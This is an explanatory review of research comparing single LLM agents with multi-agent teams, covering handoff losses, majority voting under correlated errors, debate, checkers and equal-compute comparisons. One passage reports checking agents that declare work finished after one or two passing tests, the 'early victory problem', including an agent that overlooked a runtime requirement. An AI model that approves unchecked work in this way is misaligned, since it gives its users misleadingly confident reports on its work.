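| 20 | 12% | 65% | 32% |
| 50 | 0.5% | 35% | 1.5% |

When the aggregator chooses only at the end, the team is at most *rN* times as likely to succeed as the single agent, which is just under three times here. The team's advantage can grow without limit only if the correct choice is made after every step, as in the voting used to solve the million-move Tower of Hanoi. In the debates that Tang and colleagues ran, agents instead exchanged whole solutions, which one more agent then summarised.

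A large relative advantage can also be of little practical use. At 200 steps, the team that chooses after every step would succeed millions of times as often as the single agent, but still only about 1% of the time.

The proof also assumes that the agents' attempts are independent, even though they come from one model and the agents have read one another's answers. It puts no limit on computation, so the team can make *N* attempts at every step. It doesn't model a single agent getting worse as its context fills or a team handing over summaries. Anchan and Sen therefore class it as a result about repeating work, although others often cite it as evidence for dividing work.

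Tang and colleagues tested Qwen-2.5-32B on 900 maths problems with depths and widths of 2 to 4, and on 2,500 short essays that had to include given keywords. The advantage of debate grew with both depth and width, but more with depth. On the essays, the team and the single agent scored within about 5% of each other for quality. The single agent did worse mainly because it more often broke requirements such as using every keyword. The team also used more computation, so extra attempts could explain some of the gains.

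### A model with both kinds of loss

Anchan and Sen's model defines a step's loss as the negative natural logarithm of its chance of success. A step that succeeds 99% of the time has a loss of about 0.01, and one that succeeds 80% of the time has a loss of about 0.22. If steps fail independently and all must succeed, their losses add up to a total *L*, and the task succeeds with probability *e*^(−*L*). The model gives both systems the same thinking budget per step.

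A single agent starts with *c₀* tokens and gains *k* at each step, so it has *c₀* + *kt* tokens in its context at step *t*. An agent in a team starts with the task statement and a note of *s* tokens from the agent before it (here *s* is a length, not the success rate that Tang and colleagues call *s*). Its shorter context makes each step less likely to fail, but each handoff adds a loss, *h*.

A note drops details, but it also shortens the context, which should reduce the loss. To separate the two effects, Anchan and Sen run the same steps once from the full history and once from the note, and subtract the first loss from the second. They then add back the reduction they expect from the shorter context, which they estimate from separate measurements of how failures rise with context load. The result is the handoff loss *h*, the loss due to the note apart from its effect on context length.

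Their illustration is a ledger that an agent must reconcile one transaction at a time, with these assumed values:

- a loss per step of 0.002, plus 0.000005 for every token in the context
- 1,000 tokens at the start and 400 more per transaction
- notes of 300 tokens
- a handoff loss of 0.02

Suppose first that a new agent takes over after every transaction. Each new agent has 1,700 tokens in its context and a loss of 0.0105, or about a 1% chance of failure. The single agent's chance of failure is about 5% at the 22nd transaction and 19% at the 100th. Its loss at step *t* exceeds a new agent's by 0.002(*t* − 1) − 0.0015. At the second transaction the difference is only 0.0005, so a handoff that adds 0.02 adds more loss than it removes. From the 12th transaction on, each handoff removes more loss than it adds, but the team's total loss doesn't drop below the single agent's until the 22nd.

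In general, if the loss rises by λ for each token of context, handing off after every step wins when the number of steps *L* satisfies

*L* > 2(*h* + λ*s*) / (λ*k*)

With the assumed values, the right-hand side is 21.5, so dividing the work is worthwhile for 22 or more transactions. Xu and colleagues proved that such a threshold can exist, and this formula estimates where it is.

Handing off after every step is rarely the best way to divide the work. If each agent handles *m* steps, its growing context adds about λ*km*/2 to the average loss per step, while the handoff adds *h*/*m*. For long tasks, the sum is smallest at

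*m* = √(2*h* / (λ*k*))

For the ledger, this gives 4.47, so each agent should handle four or five transactions. With five each, the team starts to outperform a single agent at eight transactions instead of 22. The next table shows the same model's results for a ledger of 100 transactions.

| Transactions per agent | Chance that every step is right |
|---|---|
| 1 | 4.8% |
| 5 | 16% |
| 10 | 12% |
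| 20 | 5.0% |
| 100 (single agent) | 0.002% |

If accuracy does not fall as the context grows, λ is zero and every handoff is a pure loss, so the single agent always does at least as well. This matches Tran and Kiela's conclusion. If accuracy falls and then levels off, whether dividing the work helps can depend on the size of each agent's share. In one of Anchan and Sen's examples, a team that hands off after every step never beats the single agent, but a team that gives each agent two steps always does on tasks of 28 or more steps.

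The crossover also depends on what counts as a failure. In the pilot with missing answer lines, arithmetic errors did not rise detectably with context load, so they alone would give no reason to divide the work. If missing answer lines also count as failures and each step adds 400 tokens, dividing the work would help from 103 steps with a handoff loss of 0.02 and from 131 steps with a loss of 0.05.

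When the analyst reconciles forty reports of 13,000 tokens each, one report could count as a step. With the ledger's assumed values, the formula assigns each agent one report. If her model's loss rose only a tenth as fast with context, each agent should take two or three. If each handoff were also ten times as damaging, with about an 18% chance of ruining the job, each agent should take about eight. These values are invented, but she could estimate the real ones by checking a sample of the agent's steps at different context loads, then running a few of those steps both from a note and from the full history.

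### The ledger test

Anchan and Sen then ran the ledger task with gpt-oss-20b, the same model they used in the pilot. Each ledger began with a balance of 50,000 and had 20, 50 or 100 transactions, each padded with memo lines to about 400 tokens. Some transactions depended on earlier ones. For example, a transaction might release a hold placed 3 to 12 transactions earlier and give only the hold's ID, so the agent had to find the amount in its context or in a note.

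The single agent worked through each ledger in one conversation, with one model call per transaction. The team started a new conversation after every five transactions. At each handoff, the outgoing agent wrote a note with the balance, all open holds, and the IDs and amounts of the last twelve transactions. Both systems worked on the same 100 ledgers at each length.

The single agent's failure rate rose with its context load, from 2.7% per step below 2,000 tokens to 18.5% at 13,000 to 16,000 and 71% above 36,000. These rates come from 17,000 steps in all. Anchan and Sen counted a step as correct if the balance changed by the right amount, even if the balance was already wrong. But some transactions charged a percentage fee, which came out wrong whenever the balance was wrong, so Anchan and Sen left fees out of their predictions. Without fees, the failure rate rose from 2.1% to 68%.

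Unlike in the pilot, the agent had to use the earlier text, which contained the agent's own mistakes. Sinha and colleagues found that such mistakes lead to more, so the rise probably comes from both a longer context and a growing record of errors. The single agent also reasoned for longer as its context grew, and 5.1% of its calls reached the 512-token limit, compared with 0.13% of the team's. Both may have contributed to the rise.

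Anchan and Sen estimated the handoff loss on another 100 ledgers. After twelve transactions, they ran the next five both from the full history and from a note. Steps failed 5.2% of the time when they started from the history and 2.0% when they started from the note. After adjusting for context length, they estimated a handoff loss of 0.036, which includes the risk that a note gives the wrong balance. The 95% interval is −0.10 to 0.18, so the true loss could be zero or five times the estimate. At the estimated loss, the best share is about 4.8 transactions per agent, close to the five they had chosen beforehand, but at a loss of 0.18 it would be about eleven.

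The table shows how often the final balance was right. It also compares the model's prediction for the team with the share of ledgers on which the team got every non-fee transaction right and carried the balance over correctly at each handoff.

| Transactions | Single agent, final balance right | Team, final balance right | Team, every step right (predicted) | Team, every step right (observed) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
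| 20 | 49% | 64% | 61% | 69% |
| 50 | 4% | 18% | 27% | 24% |
| 100 | 0% | 10% | 7% | 11% |

The team did better at every length, although the difference in final balances at 20 transactions was barely significant (*p* = 0.049). The predictions for the team used no data from its runs and were within nine percentage points of the results. But Anchan and Sen settled the details of their analysis only after all the runs had finished, so this is a weaker test than a prediction fixed in advance.

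The team did better than the single agent but still got most of the longer ledgers wrong. To get 90% of the 100-transaction ledgers entirely right, a system would need to succeed on about 99.9% of its steps. Short contexts alone did not bring this model close to that rate, because its agents still failed on about 3% of steps just after a handoff. The million-move Tower of Hanoi run used voting to avoid errors on individual steps and complete handoffs to avoid losing information between agents.

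The notes probably made the team's job unusually easy. No transaction referred back more than twelve places, and every note listed the last twelve transactions, so a correct note contained everything the next agent could need. Handoffs in the hospital job could lose much more information.

The experiment also did not test the model's prediction that a single agent does better on short tasks. The predicted crossover was at 10 transactions, with an uncertainty range of 6 to 27, but the shortest ledgers had 20. Runs on both sides of 10 would show whether the crossover exists. Results from one small language model on one kind of task are also weak evidence of where the crossover would fall for a leading model. Anchan and Sen expect it to move to longer tasks as language models get better with long contexts.

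The comparison did not equalise total computation. Both systems had the same token limit per step, but the team's notes came on top of that. For 20 transactions, the team generated 1,611 tokens per ledger and the single agent 806. For 100 transactions, both generated about 10,000. The single agent reread its history at every step, so at 100 transactions it processed 2 million input tokens per ledger, ten times as many as the team.

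The "team members" were all the same model with the same job, working one after another, so a single agent using compaction would do essentially the same thing. The result is therefore evidence that clearing the context helps, but not that specialised roles or collaboration do.

### Stronger models gain less

In *When Do Multi-Agent Systems Help?*, Yu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) develop a similar theory and test it on three models. They prove that a team that passes on its full context can do anything a single agent can, so any difference between the two comes from compressing the messages. They argue that stronger models cope better with distracting text, so they gain less from compression and lose more from missing details.

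They compared a team with a single agent that followed the same list of subtasks but kept everything in its context. The table shows the team's advantage in percentage points. The ALFWorld tasks are simulated chores, the WebShop tasks are simulated purchases, and the TravelPlanner tasks are to plan a travel itinerary.

| Task | What the next agent needs | Qwen2.5-7B | GPT-4o-mini | Qwen3.5-27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
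| ALFWorld | An object's location | +19.4 | +15.7 | +2.3 |
| WebShop | Product details and prices | +8.0 | +8.6 | −0.3 |
| WorkBench | Exact IDs and times | −0.5 | −8.6 | −1.4 |
| TravelPlanner, strict requirements | Most of the itinerary | +1.7 | +16.1 | −23.3 |

For the strongest model, Qwen3.5-27B, the team had a small advantage where a short note was enough, but a large disadvantage on TravelPlanner's strict requirements, which depend on the whole itinerary. Yu and colleagues also removed the object's location and state from the ALFWorld notes. Success fell by 1.5 points for the two weaker models and 5.2 points for Qwen3.5-27B, which supports the idea that stronger models lose more from missing details. The drops may be small because the second agent could search for the object.

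The theory is hard to test precisely, because Yu and colleagues did not measure its weight for model ability and used their own judgment to decide how much information each task's notes had to contain. Their main comparison also favors the team, since the single agent had to follow the team's list of subtasks. On ALFWorld with Qwen3.5-27B, an ordinary single agent succeeded 90.3% of the time and the team 89.5%. With Qwen2.5-7B, the team still did better, at 54.5% to 36.6%.

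## Giving the same question to several agents: voting, debate and checking

Agents make mistakes even on short texts. In the ledger experiment, new agents got about 3% of their steps wrong just after a handoff. Giving the same question to several agents is meant to catch such mistakes. The agents can vote, debate or check one another's answers. How much this helps depends on how often they make the same mistake.

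### What a majority vote gains

Suppose the agent gets 5.5% of the hospital table's cells wrong, which is 22 of the 400. The analyst runs it three times and keeps the entry that at least two runs agree on. If each run errs independently with probability ε, the vote goes wrong only when two or three runs do, with probability

3ε²(1 − ε) + ε³

For ε = 5.5% this is about 0.9%, or three or four wrong cells instead of 22. An actual vote can do better than the formula, because the wrong runs may give different wrong figures, and the right figure can then win with fewer than half of the votes. When the runs are separate chains of reasoning from one model, researchers call the method self-consistency.

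Runs of one model on one document are unlikely to be independent, because a confusing footnote confuses all of them. The simplest way to model this is a shared shock. With probability ρ, every run gets the same outcome, as if one run had been copied, and otherwise the runs err independently. Anchan and Sen show that the vote's error is then

ρε + (1 − ρ) × (error of an independent vote)

Extra runs shrink only the second term, so the error cannot fall below ρε. Anchan and Sen chose values to resemble their pilot, with ε at 5.5% and ρ at 0.12, which gives a minimum error of about 0.7%.

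| Runs voting | Independent mistakes | Shared shock, ρ = 0.12 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.5% | 5.5% |
| 3 | 0.9% | 1.4% |
| 5 | 0.15% | 0.8% |
| 9 | 0.005% | 0.7% |

Nine independent runs would very probably fill in the whole table correctly. With the shared shock, nine runs leave two or three wrong cells, and ninety runs would leave as many. This error floor depends on the pattern of correlation between runs as well as its strength. Other patterns with the same correlation of 0.12 could put the floor as high as 3.1%.

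### How often models fail together

A ρ of 0.12 looks optimistic. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, found a correlation of 0.80 between the errors of repeated runs of one strong model, and 0.42 between those of six different models of similar accuracy. Under the shared-shock formula, a 5.5% error rate could then fall no lower than 4.4% for the repeated runs and 2.3% for the mixed team. In practice, with three answers each, the mixed team beat the repeated runs by about 2.7 percentage points on average, although the advantage was smaller and not significant on a set of maths problems.

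A vote among models of unequal quality tends to be less accurate than the best model alone, because weaker models can outvote it when it is right. Chen tested all 455 possible teams of three from a pool of 15 models. On average, a simple vote scored 10 points below the team's best member on hard questions and 2 points below on easier ones.

A vote also can't return an answer that no run gave. All 67 models in Chen's larger pool were wrong on 17 of 330 competition maths problems, so no vote among them could score above 94.8%. This limit depends on how the question is asked. When Chen gave a group of models 79 science questions as multiple choice, at least one model got each question right, but without the options, all the models failed on the same 10. Most of the analyst's cells are also open questions, with no options to choose from.

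A majority vote can miss the right answer even when some model has it. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), at least one of 15 models was correct on 98.4% of the questions, but their majority vote scored 84.3%, lower than the best single model's 90.5%. Models that got a multiple-choice question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, expressed the problem as a number of independent votes. Nine models from seven families, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, judged how pairs of sentences were related, for instance whether one followed from the other. Kohli used a standard formula for *k* voters whose errors have an average correlation of φ:

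effective votes = *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)φ)

With nine judges and a φ of 0.391, the panel was equivalent to 2.18 independent votes, and adding more similar judges could not raise that above about 2.6. The panel scored 72.0% and its best member 71.8%. On two other datasets, the best member beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 points. Weighting the judges by accuracy recovered little of the lost benefit. Kohli counted the majority view of 100 people as correct, and many of the sentence pairs were ambiguous, so some of the shared "errors" may be defensible readings.

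Better models may not make agents' errors more independent. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models had more similar errors. In forecasting, where nobody can look up the answer, *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters.

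### When agreement misleads

Voting makes repeated results agree more often, whether or not it makes them more accurate. Suppose some of the hospital reports print last year's deficit in the first column, and on those reports each run has a 70% chance of copying the wrong column. A single run is right 30% of the time, and two runs agree 58% of the time. A majority vote of nine runs is right only 10% of the time, but two such votes agree 82% of the time.

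This happens because a vote moves the result towards the model's most common answer. In Hägele and colleagues' terms, voting reduces variance but not bias. An analyst who judges her system by whether repeated runs produce the same table would conclude that voting had fixed it, even if its most common answer is wrong.

Unanimous answers are still more likely to be right. Kohli's nine judges all agreed on 319 of 1,000 items and were right on 90.9% of those, compared with about 63% of the rest. But nine independent judges of the same accuracy would have been right on 99.99% of the unanimous items. If the analyst reviews only the cells where her runs disagree, she will catch many of the errors that vary between runs but miss those that every run makes.

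### Debate

Yilun Du and colleagues published the best-known debate procedure in 2023. Several copies of one model read one another's answers and revise their own for a few rounds, and the program takes the majority answer. Du's team reported better reasoning and factual accuracy than with a single agent.

But a debate also collects several answers, so part of the gain could come from voting. In 2024 Qineng Wang and colleagues found that a single agent with a strong prompt that included worked examples did about as well as a group discussion. The same year Andries Smit and colleagues found that debate did not reliably beat self-consistency and was sensitive to its settings, such as how readily the agents agreed with each other.

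Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *Debate or Vote*, separated the effects of voting and debate. Five copies of a small model answered questions from seven benchmarks, covering subjects such as arithmetic, medicine and common sense. The study compared a vote on the copies' first answers with a vote after several rounds of debate. The table gives average accuracy.

| Method | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
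| One agent | 72.1% | 62.0% |
| Five agents, vote without debate | 76.9% | 72.4% |
| Debate, everyone sees every answer, two rounds | 73.8% | 69.3% |
| The same debate, five rounds | 70.5% | 67.6% |
| Debate through a central agent, two rounds | 65.5% | 60.9% |

The plain vote had the best average for both models, and longer debates mostly did worse. Debate won on some benchmarks, such as medical questions, where Qwen's debates scored 81% to 82% and its vote scored 79%. With a 32-billion-parameter model, tested on two benchmarks, the vote and the best debates scored almost the same.

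Choi and colleagues also proved that, under certain conditions, debate does not change an agent's average chance of being right. They model an agent's belief as a set of counts, one for each possible answer. An agent with six counts for the right answer and four for a wrong one gives the right answer 60% of the time. During the debate, it reads five answers and adds one count for each. If the other agents are copies with the same belief, it will read three right answers and two wrong ones on average, which brings its counts to nine and six, or 60% again. In one debate it may read four right answers and rise to 67%, and in another it may read only one and fall to 47%, but these changes cancel out on average. Mathematicians call such a process a martingale. For a team of unlike agents, Choi and colleagues prove a similar result about a measure of the whole group's belief.

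The proof assumes that agents only count answers, so a right answer is no more persuasive than a wrong one. That is reasonable when agents can offer only opinions, but less so when one can cite a footnote on page 61 and the others can check it. In an artificial experiment that showed how much this could matter, Choi and colleagues made any agent that reached the right answer keep it, and accuracy after debate rose to between 82% and 84%. That rule requires knowing the answers, so they also tried realistic rules, such as having an agent keep an answer that matched the majority. These rules improved the debates, but their average accuracy was still slightly below that of the plain vote.

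A likely reason debate did worse than voting is that agents become more alike after reading one another's answers, so the final vote contains fewer independent opinions than a vote on their first answers. An unchanged average belief doesn't by itself explain the difference.

*Are Two Minds Better Than One?* (Stănescu, Chiper and colleagues, 2026) reports a more favourable result. One agent planned a solution, a second criticised the plan and attempted the problem, and a third chose between them. With GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o on 30 questions, this scored 78.3%, compared with 64.9% for a single call, a gap of about eight answers out of 60. The experiment did not compare the debate with a vote among three separate answers. It also capped each call at 300 tokens, so the debate could use three times as many tokens as the single call. The third agent sometimes preferred a long, confident answer to a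 short, correct one.

Giving the agents different roles has had mixed results. In one of Choi and colleagues' tests, a team that included a "doctor" and a "psychologist" scored 84.2% on medical questions by debating and 82.4% by voting. On school maths, a team that included a "mathematician" and a "lawyer" scored 93.7% by voting and at most 89.0% by debating. One model played all the roles, which were assigned only through prompts. Chen's evidence for mixing different models comes from combining their answers, not from having them debate. We can't tell from Stănescu and colleagues' experiment whether debate beats a vote that uses the same number of tokens.

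### Checking and retrying

A checker looks for mistakes in finished work and sends the work back if it finds any. Suppose a step goes wrong with probability *e*, the checker catches a share *q* of the mistakes, and a retry fails with probability *r*. Anchan and Sen give the error that remains after one check and one retry as

*e*(1 − *q*) + *e* × *q* × *r*

The first part is the mistakes the checker misses, and the second is those it catches but the retry doesn't fix. With an error of 5.5%, a checker that catches 80% of mistakes, and a retry as reliable as the first attempt, the remaining error is 1.1% + 0.24%, or about 1.3%. The hospital table would have about five wrong cells instead of 22. If a quarter of the mistakes come from footnotes that the checker also misreads, it catches only 60% of all mistakes, and about ten wrong cells remain. In both cases, the checker missed most of the remaining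 errors.

Luo, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?*, measured how well ten agents checked their own work on computer tasks done by typing commands. For each run, the researchers recreated the first complete solution, scored it with the official test and compared that score with the result of the agent's own checks. The agents almost always checked, but they caught only 61% of the wrong solutions and repaired only 49% of those they caught. At those rates, the formula leaves 70% of the original errors in place, or about 15 wrong cells in the hospital table. Checking was still worthwhile, as accuracy rose by an average of 25 points between the first complete solution and the final one.

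Only 52% of the solutions that passed the agents' own checks were correct, partly because most of the first solutions were wrong. In a table where 94.5% of the cells are already right, about 98% of the cells passed by a checker with the same error rates would be correct. But the checker would also flag around 50 cells, of which only about 14 would be wrong, because it would raise false alarms on some of the many correct cells. The formula leaves out these false alarms, and a retry prompted by one could make a correct cell wrong.

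### Does a fresh checker catch more?

An agent that checks its work in the same context rereads the reasoning behind any mistake, which may make the mistake look right. *Cross-Context Review* (Song, 2026) cites a study by Tsui in which 14 open models failed to correct 64.5% of the errors in their own output, although they could correct identical errors presented as someone else's. Anchan and Sen call the advantage of a checker with a fresh context plausible but not established.

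Song tested it by planting 150 errors in 30 pieces of code, documents and presentation scripts, then having Claude Opus 4.6 review them. The scores, out of 100%, combine the share of real errors found with the share of reported errors that were real.

| Review | Score |
|---|---|
| Fresh session, finished work only | 28.6% |
| Same session, one review | 27.1% |
| Fresh session, with the original request | 23.8% |
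| Same session, second review | 21.7% |

The fresh session clearly beat a second review in the old session, but its lead over a single review there was not significant. Song first reported that lead as clear, then withdrew the claim after excluding one run whose records could not be verified. No method worked well, and the fresh reviewer found 27% of the errors and reported about two false ones for every real one. Repeating the review may make the results worse. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026) describes another experiment by Song in which a second round of review increased false alarms by 62%.

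Stronger evidence for a separate checker comes from programming. *Rethinking Verification in Agent Harnesses* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared 17 ways of checking the work of seven coding models on about thirty tasks from each of two benchmarks. A separate critic that started with a fresh context raised accuracy by 5.9 to 9.5 points on Terminal-Bench and by 3.9 to 6.6 points on SWE-bench Verified, and raised the cost by at most 25%. The best method of sending the agent back to check its own work gained 6.0 and 6.2 points respectively, but methods of this kind raised the cost by roughly 50% to 75%.

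In one task, an agent wrote a pattern to find dates in a log file, tested it and declared the job finished. The critic tried a line with the date before the network address, which the pattern missed, and the agent then fixed the pattern. Much of a critic's value seems to come from finding cases the author hasn't thought of.

The critic was always Qwen3.7-Plus, a different model from the seven it checked, so the experiment can't separate the effect of a fresh context from the effect of a second model. The results give little reason to hide the agent's history from the critic. On Terminal-Bench, critics that could read the whole history helped more than those that saw only the changes, while SWE-bench Verified showed no consistent difference. Using four critics instead of one raised accuracy on Terminal-Bench by another three points.

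### A different model as the checker

A checker from another company might seem more independent, but the gain can be small. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, calculate how often two models both accept a false claim from their error rates, *p₁* and *p₂*, and the correlation ρ between their errors:

*p₁p₂* + ρ√(*p₁*(1 − *p₁*)*p₂*(1 − *p₂*))

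Suppose one model accepts 10% of false claims and the other 5%. If the correlation between their errors is 0.36, about 2.9% of false claims are accepted by both. Lowering the correlation to 0.26 reduces this to 2.2%, while halving the weaker model's error rate instead reduces it to 2.0%.

Gorbett and colleagues measured those two correlations among 15 open models, for pairs from the same family and pairs from different families. Despite the lower correlation, both models in a pair from different families accepted 8.9% of the false claims, hardly fewer than the 9.8% for pairs from the same family. With a second method, pairs from different families did slightly worse. Both methods use the models' internal activity instead of their written answers. In the written answers, up to 37% of the claims that two models both accepted were false, although that share depends on how many false claims the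 test contains. A more accurate checker is therefore probably a better choice than one that is merely from a different family.

Gorbett and colleagues also found a way to expose some shared errors without knowing the correct answers. They gave each model a claim and its opposite separately, such as "sixty-one is larger than seventy-two" and "sixty-one is smaller than seventy-two". A model that accepts both must be wrong about one of them. The analyst could ask in separate prompts whether a hospital's deficit rose and whether it fell. This would not catch a model that answers both questions wrongly.

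### Checkers that stop too early

Anthropic says the most serious failure of checking agents is approving work after running one or two tests and seeing them pass. It calls this the "early victory problem" and gives no figures for how often it happens. Zhang and colleagues describe a similar lapse by an agent checking its own work. Asked to speed up a database query, the agent confirmed that the new query gave the same output but missed the requirement on running time.

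Anthropic advises developers to name the exact checks, to require all of them before the checker may approve anything, and to include inputs that should fail. If told only to "make sure the table is right", the checker might approve the table before checking it thoroughly. The analyst could instead have the checker give a page number for each of the 400 figures and, for each "not reported", list the sections it searched. She could also put wrong values in a few cells beforehand. If the checker approves those cells, its approval of the others is weak evidence that they are correct.

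## Single agents and teams compared under equal compute

Votes, debates and checkers all use extra tokens, and so does nearly every team. Suppose a team of five agents gets 2% of the cells in the hospital table wrong, while a single agent gets 5.5% wrong. If the team used five times as many tokens, the fair comparison is with a vote among five runs of the single agent. By the shared-shock formula, that vote would get about 0.8% of the cells wrong, which is fewer than the team.

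Anthropic estimates that teams use three to ten times as many tokens as single agents, and attributes the difference to copying context into each agent, sending messages, and summarising results for handoffs. In one of its experiments, agents with separate roles as planner, implementer, tester and reviewer used more tokens on coordination than on the work itself.

### What has to be equal

"Equal compute" can mean equal thinking tokens, total tokens, money, steps or waiting time, and a team can beat a single agent by one measure and lose by another. On Anchan and Sen's longest ledgers, for example, the team and the single agent generated about the same number of tokens, but the single agent read far more. Systems with the same cap may also use different amounts of compute, since one may stop long before it reaches the cap.

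The three main comparisons published since late 2025 accounted for compute differently. Tran and Kiela capped thinking tokens, Kim and colleagues tried to match reasoning tokens and steps, and Jwalapuram and colleagues compared accuracy with cost in dollars.

### Questions that combine several facts

Tran and Kiela tested Qwen3-30B, a 70-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, and Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro on two sets of questions, FRAMES and MuSiQue. Each MuSiQue question they used required four linked facts. The prompts contained the question but no documents, so the models had to answer from memory. The single agent could spend the whole thinking budget on one attempt, while each team had to divide the same budget among its members:

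- In the *sequential* team, a planner split the question into ordered steps and a separate agent carried out each one.
- In the *parallel subtasks* team, agents worked on independent parts of the question.
- In the *roles* team, two agents solved the question, one extracted facts and one looked for pitfalls.
- In the *debate*, two agents answered and then criticised each other's answers.
- In the *ensemble*, agents answered separately and a judge picked one answer.

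The table gives average accuracy over the four models and two question sets at four of the six budgets.

| System | 100 tokens | 500 tokens | 1,000 tokens | 10,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 29.0% | 39.0% | 41.8% | 42.6% |
| Sequential | 36.4% | 37.6% | 37.9% | 38.7% |
| Parallel subtasks | 32.2% | 34.2% | 36.9% | 39.9% |
| Roles | 36.3% | 36.5% | 38.1% | 42.3% |
| Debate | 37.0% | 38.0% | 38.8% | 42.0% |
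| Ensemble | 28.0% | 31.0% | 33.3% | 42.0% |

With a budget of 100 tokens, which is too few for useful reasoning, most of the teams beat the single agent. The budget didn't count the messages agents wrote to one another, so the teams may have won because they had more room to write. From 500 tokens up, the single agent had the best average, and debate was the most consistently strong team.

At a budget of 10,000 tokens, the best teams had almost caught up with single agents, but they used far more of the budget. On FRAMES, Qwen3 scored 26.3% both as a single agent and as an ensemble, but the single agent used about 1,300 thinking tokens per question and the ensemble used about 5,600.

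Teams scored higher in some cases. On MuSiQue with a budget of 5,000 tokens, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 41.9% as a single agent and 47.0% in a debate. A longer prompt telling the single agent to consider several interpretations before answering raised its score to 45.5%, closing most of the gap. Tran and Kiela conclude that a single agent was best or statistically tied at every budget above 100 tokens, but for this model that conclusion depends on including the result from the longer prompt.

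Several details make the precise numbers less secure:

- Google treats Gemini's thinking budget as a guide, not a hard limit. At a budget of 1,000, Gemini 2.5 Flash reported about 600 thinking tokens for both the single agent and the sequential team, but the team's visible reasoning was twice as long.
- Some of the confidence intervals can't be right. Qwen3's sequential team scored 22.6% on MuSiQue at 500 tokens, but its 95% interval runs from 22.9% to 23.5%. With nearly 1,200 questions, an interval should be about five points wide. Wider intervals would turn more of the differences into ties.
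- Each model graded its own answers against the correct ones.

Tran and Kiela also compared which MuSiQue questions Gemini 2.5 Flash got right as a single agent and as a sequential team. Only the single agent was right on 124, only the team on 72, both on 265 and neither on 714. The team's reasoning mentioned about twice as many people, places and things as the single agent's. That breadth helped when the single agent had searched too narrowly, but it also led the team away from the question. In 23 of the 124 questions that only the single agent got right, the team found the correct answer in its reasoning but left it out of its final answer.

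The teams in this test had little to gain from shorter contexts, because there was no long text to divide. To imitate a model that uses its context badly, Tran and Kiela corrupted the reasoning Qwen3 wrote before its answer. When they masked 30% of that text or replaced it with random tokens, the single agent did better. At 50% the two systems were closer, and at 70% the sequential team was ahead. When they deleted text instead, the single agent stayed slightly ahead even at the heaviest level. When they added irrelevant sentences on similar topics, the team never led.

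This is weak evidence about long documents, because overlooking a footnote among half a million tokens is a different problem from having corrupted reasoning. The corruption affected only the models' own reasoning. A sequential team writes out the result of each step as a separate message, and those messages probably survived intact.

### Six kinds of work

The broadest comparison is *Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2026), published in *Nature Machine Intelligence*. It covers 260 configurations, each combining one model, one structure and one benchmark. The abstract of an earlier preprint, *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025), still describes 180 configurations, four benchmarks and a better-fitting statistical model, although the preprint's later sections use the same headline figures as the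 journal. The journal's figures supersede the older ones.

The models came from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, and most were available in 2025, such as GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Each model worked alone and in four kinds of team, none of which used a simple majority vote. In *independent* teams, three agents worked separately and a program joined their answers without comparing them. *Centralised* teams had an orchestrator and three subagents, *decentralised* teams had three agents that debated, and *hybrid* teams combined an orchestrator with direct messages between agents.

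The table gives average success rates from the preprint. Those marked "about" are calculated from its percentage changes.

| Benchmark | Single agent | Best team | Worst team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance Agent (questions for a junior analyst) | 34.9% | 63.1%, centralised | about 55%, independent |
| BrowseComp-Plus (web research) | 31.8% | 34.7%, decentralised | about 21%, independent |
| Workbench (office tasks) | 62.9% | 66.4%, decentralised | about 56%, independent |
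| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 52.2% | 51.1%, hybrid | 44.4%, independent |
| Terminal-Bench (command-line tasks) | 34.4% | 35.0%, independent | 27.8%, centralised |
| PlanCraft (making items in Minecraft) | 56.8% | 34.6%, hybrid | 17.0%, independent |

Averaged over all benchmarks and teams, teamwork barely changed the success rate, but its effect varied greatly between tasks. A finance question often splits into parts that agents can research at the same time, such as regulatory news, company filings and effects on operations. Making a wall in Minecraft takes three steps in a fixed order: look up the recipe, place the blocks and craft the item. The centralised teams assigned one agent to look up the recipe and another to check an inventory that all the agents could already see, and used up their budget on messages.

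In the hospital job, extracting the facts resembles the finance questions, while settling the merger is closer to PlanCraft.

### A rule of thumb for when teams help

The best predictor of whether a team would help was how well the single agent did. Kim and colleagues found that extra agents were unlikely to improve results when the single agent's success rate was above about 45%. This was the only finding in their statistical analysis that held up both when they corrected for testing many factors at once and when they allowed for results within one benchmark being related.

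The rule predicted whether teams would help in 94% of the validation cases on SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench. Each case used only 20 tasks, so one task changes a score by five points. The published scores reproduce the 94% if each single agent is compared with the best of its four teams. Among single agents that scored above 45%, only GPT-5 on SWE-bench Verified did better in a team, with 70% against 65% alone. Below 45%, some team always did better, but three of those wins were by a single task. The best of four noisy scores will often beat one noisy score by luck, so the evidence that teams help weak agents is less convincing than the evidence that they don't help strong ones.

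Whether an agent is above the 45% threshold also depends on what counts as a task. If each cell is a task, the analyst's agent gets 94.5% right, far above the threshold, and under the rule she would use one agent. If the task is a whole table with all 400 cells right, the same agent almost never succeeds, and she would use a team. Kim and colleagues call this a practical selection rule, not a universal law.

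They also fitted a model that predicts success rates from measurements such as the number of tools and how much the agents' work overlaps. It identified the best structure for 87% of configurations not used to fit it, compared with 20% for a random choice. But it explained only about 37% of the variation in success rates (cross-validated R² of 0.373). A much simpler version, using only the language model's general ability and the numbers of tools and agents, reached 0.360, so measuring how agents coordinate added little to the predictions.

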